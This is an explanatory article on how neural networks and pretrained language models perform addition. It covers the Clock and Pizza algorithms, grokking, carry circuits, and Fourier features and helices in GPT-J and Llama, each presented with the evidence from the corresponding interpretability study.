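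Choosing a different frequency doesn't widen the gap. The modulus is prime, so every frequency puts the numbers at the same 23 places in a different order, and the right answer always has two neighbours that score 0.96. However, the neighbours change. With k = 5, each number moves five places round the circle for every unit, and the neighbours of 3 are 12 and 17. With k = 8, they are 0 and 6. Adding the scores therefore separates 3 from all its rivals:

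| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.68 | −0.58 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.07 | 1.0 |
| 12 | −0.78 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.58 | 0.6 |

A few frequencies together separate the correct answer well, although no single frequency does. With only the first two frequencies, the correct answer, 3, scores 2.0 and the next-highest candidates, 2 and 4, score 1.2, a gap of 0.8. With all three frequencies, the next-highest candidates are 0 and 6, and the gap is 1.9.

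### Evidence from inside the network

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies appear appreciably in the network's embedding, and only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) matter later on. The weights connecting the 512 neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten wave patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the weights' size left over. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of each pattern the neurons produce for every pair of inputs a and b, and found that cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93–98% of the variation.

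The researchers also tried to write a formula for the network's output, which consists of about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c. A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies has only five adjustable numbers, but it accounted for 95% of the variation in those logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's reduced the loss (a measure of how little probability the right answers receive) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the output that the formula missed was mostly noise.

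Their ablations removed frequencies instead of neurons. They broke the logits down into waves, deleted some, and checked the network's performance. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, and deleting all five reduced performance to chance. Deleting all the other frequencies while keeping those five cut the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with their own formulas, and it kept working. This is a more demanding test than the ablations of heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B, which mostly showed that neurons active on a problem contribute to the answer. For example, 433 of the 512 neurons each approximately compute a simple combination of sines and cosines at one frequency. Substituting those combinations for the neurons' real activations raised the loss by 3% and had no effect on accuracy. The main results were broadly similar with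 other prime moduli and numbers of layers, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicates the analysis for addition modulo 113.

### Storing first, computing later

The network did not learn the Clock algorithm straight away. Within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), it could answer the sums it had trained on, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low for thousands more epochs before rising to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed improvement in 2022, called it grokking.

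The change looks sudden from outside, but Nanda and colleagues showed that it was gradual inside. They went back through copies of the network from different points in training and measured how well each one did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did without them. The results divide training into three phases:

- **Memorization (up to epoch 1,400).** The network learns its training sums without using the key frequencies.
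- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Accuracy hardly changes, but deleting the key frequencies does more and more damage to the network's answers on its own training sums. It is gradually switching from stored answers to the Clock algorithm.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The network loses what remains of the stored answers, and accuracy on unseen sums shoots up.

The likely cause is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks a network's weights unless they help to reduce the loss. Storing thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than calculating them all with one circuit, so weight decay favours the circuit once it exists. Consistent with this, the networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, and took much longer when it was weak. The delay also disappeared when there were enough training sums, with performance on seen and unseen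 sums improving together.

The same network, trained on the same examples, answered them correctly at epoch 1,400 by memorizing them and at epoch 14,000 by calculating. So neither a network's design nor its accuracy on sums it has already seen shows whether it memorizes or calculates.

However, networks may do more than store answers during the memorizing phase. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network without attention, which learned to add modulo 23 from three-quarters of the pairs. They also found memorization followed by two stages of improvement. But during memorization, waves of many frequencies were already growing at different speeds inside each neuron, and weight decay later removed all but the strongest. On this account, the algorithm develops from a messy early version of itself, whereas Nanda and colleagues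 describe it as replacing a separate solution.

### Pizza slices

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network can change how it adds. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to always give the two numbers equal weight. Fixed attention can add the points for a and b, but it can't multiply their coordinates as the identities require. The networks with fixed attention still reached perfect accuracy, using what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm.

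The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two points. In the example with modulus 23 and k = 1, the midpoint between 17 and 9 lies in the direction of 13 steps, half of 26. Doubling that angle gives 26 steps, which is the same position as 3. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the exact opposite direction, at 1.5 steps. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, and each half of the line runs through a thin slice of the pizza, so the network only has to identify the slice that contains the midpoint. To treat opposite slices alike, it needs absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily compute.

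The method is weak for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls near the centre, where all the slices meet. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint for 1 + 2 is 0.99 from the centre, the one for 17 + 9 is 0.46 away, and the one for 17 + 6 is only 0.07 away. Mathematically, the score for each answer shrinks by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers:

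|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the networks with fixed attention. After they removed all but one circle from one of these networks, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for 75%. With one circle, the network was 32.8% accurate and failed when the two numbers differed by particular amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it was 91.4% accurate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

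A single Pizza circle is unreliable for a predictable group of sums, and the network gets them right by running several imperfect copies in parallel. This fits poorly with the idea that an algorithm works the same way for every input.

Not every network uses circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which circular structure appeared. But when Zhong and colleagues tested their transformers that had perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may still have used imperfect circles, but Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

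### Rectangles under a curve

Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for networks with fixed attention, again adding modulo 59.

They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase, which is a shift in where its wave starts. The phase of its output wave is almost exactly twice the phase of its input wave. This pattern makes sense if the layer is approximating an integral, the area under a curve:

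∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ is the phase, which runs over a full circle, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the Clock score, apart from a constant. A standard way to estimate the area under a curve is to fill it with thin rectangles and add up their areas. In the network, each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase fixes where the rectangle stands, and its weights fix the width. (The equation leaves out the factor that depends on a − b, which is the same for every neuron at a given frequency.)

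In the main network that Yip and colleagues analysed, the rectangles came within 3–5% of the true area at all four key frequencies. They also used the interpretation to prove a limit on the error without testing every pair of inputs, which would be impossible if the neurons had no common pattern. The limit was loose, at 48–70%, because they couldn't account for errors that cancel between rectangles. They also trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting points and choice of training pairs. In 100 of these, every neuron's input frequency matched its output frequency, and the measured error was below 10% for 82% of those networks' key frequencies.

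Under this interpretation, an observer can learn little from a single neuron, because it contributes only one rectangle to the estimate of the area under a curve. Viewed alone, the neuron might look like an arbitrary rule that fires for some input pairs and promotes some answers. Its role is clear only when it is viewed with the other neurons at the same frequency.

### A majority vote

He and colleagues reached a similar view of a network that adds modulo 23, as in the worked example. Each neuron's input weights follow a single cosine wave across the 23 numbers, and so do its output weights, again with twice the phase. Together, the network's 512 neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies.

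Every neuron adds some support for the right answer, but also some for wrong answers, depending on the neuron's frequency and phase. The network adds up these contributions in what He and colleagues describe as a majority vote. Because the phases are spread evenly round the circle, most of the errors cancel, while the support for the right answer accumulates.

They proved how well this works for an idealized version of the network, with perfectly balanced neurons that square their inputs. For 17 + 9 modulo 23, the logits are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer, which is 3, and −1 for nearly every other answer. The exceptions are 11 and 18, which are twice 17 and twice 9 modulo 23. Both get 4.75, less than half the value for the right answer. These two errors come from the factor in the Pizza formula that depends on a − b, which is not completely cancelled.

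As a further check, He and colleagues changed the function that turns each real neuron's input into its activation, without retraining the network. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, close to guessing, with the cube. The absolute value and the square treat positive and negative inputs alike, as the Pizza algorithm requires, and the cube does not.

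The many weak contributions in this network can be added in any order, much like those in a bag of heuristics, yet they add up to a formula that researchers can write down, derive and test. The lack of a fixed order among the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B is therefore poor evidence that the model has no algorithm.

### One algorithm or several

The Clock and Pizza networks are more similar than they first appeared. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the logits of a supposed Pizza network, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Most of the network's neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which supports the right answer where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

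In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in one of the Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs formed a filled disc, as in a Pizza network, rather than the circle they would form if attention had already combined the angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, "does not occur naturally in practice". The networks still represent numbers as angles and score answers by cos(w(a + b − c)), so the main finding of Nanda and colleagues holds. But the account of the middle step changes, because that step seems to rely less on multiplication by attention and more on the MLP layer.

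McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all the known variants follow one template, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which a number within a certain range can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a set of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number in that range that is in both sets.

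A prime modulus such as 23 has no smaller divisors except 1, so it has no exact sets of this kind. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use approximate sets instead, made up of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the worked example, the numbers within one step of the answer are 2, 3 and 4 for k = 1; 12, 3 and 17 for k = 5; and 0, 3 and 6 for k = 8, so only the answer, 3, is in all three sets.

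The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that this number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, if the frequencies are random. By their formula, four frequencies give a network with a modulus of 113 at least an even chance of scoring every wrong answer at least 10% below the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, both in transformers and in networks made only of MLP layers. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that match its divisors.

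He and colleagues' network uses all 11 of its possible frequencies, while Nanda and colleagues' uses 5 of 56. McCracken and colleagues partly explain the difference. They found that a network uses every frequency if it has a single hidden layer and receives the numbers as raw symbols, but only a few if it learns an embedding for each number or has more layers. They don't know why these changes reduce the number of frequencies.

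Whether this amounts to one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. At that level of detail, the networks match. But the template only requires that several waves pick out overlapping groups of answers, so many ways of combining two angles would fit it. There is better evidence that the networks share a strategy than that they carry out the same steps.

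The strategy also works beyond addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a small set of frequencies in a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier studies had found no such set in these networks and concluded that they multiply in a less orderly way. The frequencies appear once the nonzero numbers are written as powers of a single number and ordered by exponent. Modulo 23, for instance, every number except 0 is a power of 5. Since 17 is 5⁷ and 9 is 5¹⁰, their product is 5¹⁷, which is 15. Multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents, and the network does that on the same kind of clock.

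### Networks that carry

Adding with angles is unusual, and some small networks learn a method closer to the one taught in school. They do ordinary addition on many-digit numbers, with one token per digit, and write the answer from left to right, one digit per pass.

Carrying is difficult for a network that writes its answer from left to right, because the first digit can depend on the last digits of the two numbers. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units, 5 + 8, produce a carry. The tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so the carry passes through both and produces the leading 1, which the network has to write first.

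*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, describes a one-layer network that handles simple carries but not long chains of them. Ablations showed that the network computes each digit of the answer one step before writing it. It reached 99% accuracy. On 555 + 446 it gave 0901 instead of 1001 because it did not pass the carry from the tens to the hundreds, which is the kind of error we would expect from a faulty algorithm.

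Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Twenty-nine of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. An accurate network adds each pair of digits without any carry and also sorts the pair into one of three cases. A total of 8 or less never produces a carry, 10 or more always does, and 9 does only if a carry arrives from the right. When the total is 9, the network uses the digits further right to determine whether there is a carry.

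The researchers found parts for each of these steps, in a workable order, in all 27 accurate networks that could add, although different attention heads performed them in different networks. In the four networks they studied most closely, patching in a different carry changed exactly the digit that the carry should affect. When they kept only 48 of the 152 parts of a five-digit network and fixed the rest at their averages, the network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48.

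These networks can't have stored the answers. There are 10 billion possible five-digit additions, and each network had about 10 million parameters and saw at most 4 million problems in training. The networks learned the procedure from examples, but after early versions failed on long chains of carries, the researchers altered 60% of the training problems to make such difficult cases more common. Even so, most of the networks trained only on subtraction fell short of the accuracy target.

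Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over algorithm in transformers*, independently found that different parts of small transformers perform different steps of addition with carrying. In two-layer networks, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each position, the second layer's attention determines where a carry is needed, and the final MLP layer adds the carry.

### One task and a small world

The standing objection to all these results is that the networks do very little. The transformer that adds modulo 113 handles only 12,769 sums, which a computer could easily store in full. It has no token for 114, so the claim that it works for every input in its domain covers only those sums. It also trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, with weight decay strong enough to discourage memorization. A language model is trained on arithmetic only occasionally, among other text, and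 has far more capacity to memorize its training data.

The researchers largely accept this. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks, and that analyzing one small network took them a great deal of manual work. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their carry circuits exist in large language models. The size of the domain is a weaker objection to their networks than to the modular arithmetic networks, because 10 billion sums are far too many to store, but the narrowness of the task is an equally strong objection to both.

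The reply is that the results prove transformers can learn algorithms from examples, which some people had doubted, and were never meant to describe language models. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied started with random weights and a list of sums, and was not given any trigonometry or even the order of the numbers. Through training, it learned a procedure that gives the right answer for nearly 9,000 pairs it had never seen. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the network as a case study for this reason. Anyone who argues that a language model only matches patterns therefore needs evidence about that model beyond the fact that it is a neural network trained to predict the next token.

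The small networks also gave researchers specific predictions to test in larger ones. If a language model uses angles to add, its representations of numbers should contain circles, and removing the frequencies of those circles should make its addition less accurate.

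## The case for a Fourier algorithm in pretrained language models

Circles are less obviously useful to a language model than to a network that adds modulo 113, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, but they can represent the parts of the answer that repeat. The last digit returns to 0 after 9, so a wave that repeats every 10 numbers can represent it. Odd and even numbers alternate, so a wave that repeats every 2 numbers can represent parity.

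In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found such waves in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers. They fine-tuned the model on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. The logit lens showed the answer emerging in stages. Between layers 20 and 30, the leading candidate was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer.

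The researchers then applied the lens to the output of each layer separately. For 15 + 93, many MLP layers favoured numbers close to 108. Other parts favoured numbers of any size that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number such as 2 or 5. For example, the MLP in layer 33 promoted even numbers, and attention in layer 40 promoted numbers with the right remainders after division by 5 and 10.

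A Fourier transform splits a pattern like this into waves of different periods. Applied to the logits for the numbers 0 to 520, it gave some strong slow waves and a few strong fast ones with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. As in the networks that add modulo 113, no single wave is enough to identify the answer. For 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 520 can put the answer in the right region but barely separates 108 from 109, while a wave with a period of 2 separates 108 from 109 but not from 208. Together, the five strongest waves peak at 108.

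To see whether the model relies on these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow ones (periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones from the outputs of its layers. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Layers filtered | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fit the theory. Removing the low-frequency components from the MLP layers tended to put its answers off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. When the high-frequency components were removed from attention instead, its answers were off by less than 6.

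Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention layers mainly compute its remainders. The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence for the waves, because the filter removes what attention writes without showing where the model computed it. An attention head can pass on a result that an earlier MLP layer produced.

The waves came from pretraining on text. When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy, showed no strong fast waves, and its wrong answers were off by 1 or 2. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it pretrained token embeddings and trained only the other weights. So the embeddings already contained a useful description of numbers that the rest of the model could learn to use.

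Fine-tuning might still have created a method of addition that ordinary language models don't use, so Zhou and colleagues looked at GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model, without fine-tuning them. Both showed waves with the same periods when the prompt contained four worked examples, and 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10. The evidence for these two models was only the pattern of waves and errors, and did not include the filtering experiment.

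### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made a much more detailed case using models with no fine-tuning. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for numbers contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also contained a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay roughly in order, as on a ruler. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two into one formula. The vector for a number a is approximately

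h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine quantities, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. C is a matrix, fitted to the model, that converts them into a vector of the model's dimension. With a single circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a spring, because as the number increases, the point moves around the circle and along the line at the same time. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the four-circle version a helix.

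They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The evidence for the period of 2 was somewhat fragile, since that period stood out when they analysed the first 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361. They therefore needed to test whether the model uses the helix that the formula describes.

For that test, they patched the first number from one sum into another, but used the vector that the helix formula gives for that number instead of the saved one. They then measured how far the logit of the original sum's answer rose. These are the results for GPT-J at the layer where each replacement worked best:

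| Replacement vector | Rise in the logit of the original answer |
|---|---|
| The model's full vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most. They are a demanding comparison because they keep part of the model's real vector, while the helix is built from a formula whose only input is the number. Even so, the helix achieved 86% of the full vector's effect, while the components achieved 74%. The small gap between the helix and the circles alone suggests that the circles carry most of the information needed for addition.

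The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but had no effect when the researchers fitted it to the numbers in a random order. Removing its directions from GPT-J's vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely. These checks make it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything.

The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. It did better than the principal components on subtracting 23, but worse on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The model may use other information about numbers for the tasks where the helix did worse.

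A model could in principle add by moving along a line of numbers instead of using circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number vectors. The fit was very close (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A small error on the line leads to a neighbouring number, but neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, so the circle can tolerate more noise.

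### From two helices to one

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add with a form of the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers on each circle. For 27 + 38, it would work like this:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 38 | Angle of the sum | What the angle says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
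| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | its last two digits are 65 |

The line separates 65 from 165. The procedure has no step that carries a 1 from the units to the tens, as the school method does. The sum of 7 and 8 wraps round to 5 on the circle with period 10, and the line and the circle with period 100 give the tens.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition in GPT-J, whose neurons have a simpler form than Llama's. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits.

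The boundary between the two groups of MLP layers comes from patching experiments. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for a + b accounted for a growing share of each MLP layer's effect, and most of that effect reached the answer through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the helix fitted the outputs less well, and the layers acted more directly on the logits. At some layers, replacing the vector at the final position with the nine-part helix for the sum worked better than replacing it with 27 principal components.

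Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for about 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of the twenty mainly carry the two numbers being added. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, take the sum from earlier MLP layers and pass it on to the logits. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, they would explain why removing fast waves from attention caused errors in the last digit even though attention hadn't calculated it.

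Individual neurons fit the account fairly well. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the researchers fixed the rest at their averages. For each of these neurons, they wrote a formula for its input using straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, where the waves have the four periods of the helix. Each formula uses 27 adjustable numbers to describe the neuron's input on 10,000 sums. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the formulas' values, the neurons kept roughly 75% of their performance. In layers 14 to 18, the formulas depended mostly on a and b separately, and in later layers mostly on a + b.

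Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of substitution in their small network. Here the substitution leaves a quarter of the performance unexplained, and it describes each neuron's inputs better than what the neurons jointly compute from those inputs.

The theory also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no link between the answers that were 10 too low and sums whose units add up to 10 or more, which suggests that the model wasn't simply failing to carry. They think the errors arise when the model reads the answer off the helix. The strongest periodic pattern in the final logits repeats every 10 numbers, so when the answer is 65, 55 and 75 also get high scores. Smaller numbers also tend to get higher logits, which favours 55.

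The biggest gap in the evidence concerns how the model combines the angles. Layers 14 to 18 take in helices for a and b and produce a helix for a + b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that does this. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles, and they note that small networks have more than one way of doing this step. The step matters because it makes the procedure a Clock algorithm rather than just a way of storing numbers.

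The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. A helix fits its representations of numbers well, but the helix for the sum had less effect on its answers than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may use modified or additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLP layers have gates. This makes it hard to compare their findings directly with the evidence for a bag of heuristics, the most detailed of which comes from the closely related Llama3-8B.

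### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues have since examined Llama-3.1-8B in much more detail, using questions about the calendar and the clock as well as ordinary sums. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and turns 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model could instead have started at August and gone halfway round.

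The model's errors suggest that it adds first and then converts the total to a month, rather than moving round a circle. When asked which month comes up to 24 months after a given one, it was always right if the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time if the count went past December. Moving round a circle should be equally easy from any starting point, whereas converting a total above 12 is an extra step that can go wrong.

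To find where the addition happens, the researchers looked for a few directions in the model's vectors that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month, and patched only those. For example, they put the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer from June to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month or the number of months gave the expected answer more than 90% of the time. Just after it, swapping the month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and the researchers could swap the result instead. The same layer stood out for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

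The circle of 12 months was present at the word "August". But at the final position, where the model combines the month with the number, probes didn't reliably find such circles until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already done the addition.

Patching between tasks gave the most direct evidence for the intermediate sum. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6 + 8 =" at layer 18 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Transfers from sums to months worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly, and transfers to weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

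In the other direction, Feucht and colleagues took the result from "six months after August" and put it into an addition prompt. The model produced 14, a number that appears in neither question. Across all the month questions, this worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They suggest that the model does not set the hundreds digit because sums of months never need one. Questions with the same answer gave different numbers if their sums differed. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they were still separate at this stage.

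The model sometimes computes the correct sum but still gives the wrong answer. It fails on "twenty months after October", for example, but patching can reveal the correct sum, 30. In patching experiments on month questions that the model got wrong, the correct sum appeared 63% of the time, so much of the difficulty lies in converting the sum into a month. How the model does that conversion is still unknown.

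The weekday results are less consistent, because sums and weekdays line up in the patching experiments only if Monday counts as 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although the same neurons are clearly important for the task.

The researchers also trained probes on ordinary sums to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used these circles to change the model's answers to calendar questions. In "four months after March", the sum is 7, which gives July. Moving the vector to the positions for 6 should make the model answer June. This worked on average, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size, and it largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". The circles affect the answer, but later layers seem to use other information too.

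### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues found the 28 neurons in layer 18 that addition shares with the calendar and clock questions by looking for neurons whose outputs point mostly in the directions that carry the sum. They tried switching off those neurons. In a separate test, they switched off all the others in that layer's MLP and left the rest of the model intact. The calendar and clock questions in these figures go no more than one full cycle ahead.

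| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The researchers chose the cutoff by eye when selecting neurons and probably missed some. With only the 28 neurons, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the neurons they missed have long periods.

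The activity of each neuron rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Neurons with different periods write in directions at right angles to one another, so the model can compute the remainder for one period without affecting the others.

Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with "four hours after 18:00". On each circle, every neuron in the group contributes an arrow whose length depends on its activity. Together the arrows point to the position of 18 + 4 = 22, though no single arrow has to point there. That position means an even number on the circle with period 2, and a remainder of 2 on the circles with periods 5, 10 and 20. The numbers 2, 22 and 42 all fit, so the model needs longer periods to identify 22.

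The group with period 2 has two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model shifted some probability from the right month to the months on either side, which have the wrong parity. Zhou and colleagues had proposed that fast waves play this role of keeping the parity correct.

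Llama's neurons may also supply part of the missing step in the Clock algorithm. The identities for adding angles require multiplication, and each neuron in Llama's MLP layers computes two quantities from its input and multiplies them. On the questions about hours, one quantity depends mostly on the starting time and the other mostly on the number of hours to add in 17 of the 28 neurons. In neuron 8887, for example, one quantity is high when the starting time is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number of hours leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5.

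This multiplication comes much closer to explaining how the model combines the angles than anything Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, whose neurons don't multiply in this way. But Feucht and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and it fits ordinary addition less well. For prompts such as "18 + 4 =", all 28 neurons took both of the quantities they multiply from a mixture of the two numbers. The researchers also did not test the hypothesis by replacing the neurons with formulas for multiplying waves.

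### Waves that do no arithmetic

Finding waves in a system's number embeddings is not enough to show that it does arithmetic with them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose team included all four researchers from the GPT-2 study, found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every type of language model it examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models that are not transformers, and older systems that only assign a vector to each word. The waves even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, and such a count can't add. They presumably appear there because people write round numbers more often than others.

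Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear probe could sort numbers by remainder from their embeddings. They trained two models on the same web text: a transformer with about 300 million parameters and an LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a memory as it processes text. For the transformer, the probe identified a number's remainder after division by 10 (its last digit) about 87% of the time. For the LSTM, it did no better than guessing, even though the LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger.

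The reason is that the strength of a wave depends on how far apart the groups are on average, while sorting also depends on how spread out each group is. Fu and colleagues give an example in which each number n from 0 to 999 has a single coordinate:

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

If B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 all lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so the two groups are easy to separate. If B is 31, 7 is at 35 and 17 is at 66, with nine numbers with other last digits between them, and a linear probe can do little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe can find remainders only if there is a wave of the right period, but that such a wave doesn't guarantee success, however strong it is.

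The two properties also come from different features of the training text. The waves need only the frequencies of numbers, while usable remainders depend largely on the text around each number. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer still developed the waves, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they instead swapped in numbers from other documents, keeping the numbers' order but not the words around them, the probe's accuracy on the last digit fell from about 87% to 36%.

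Training on arithmetic alone can also produce both properties, but only under some conditions. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each token of the answer is then a sum that wraps around at 1,000, and the networks reliably learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When the sums were small enough for each number to fit in one token, nothing had to wrap, and the networks developed no consistent pattern. This is consistent with the earlier result that GPT-2-XL did not develop fast waves when it learned small sums from scratch.

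Large pretrained models pass the test that the LSTM fails. In GPT-2, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, linear probes sorted numbers almost perfectly by their remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, so these models have the information that the Fourier account requires.

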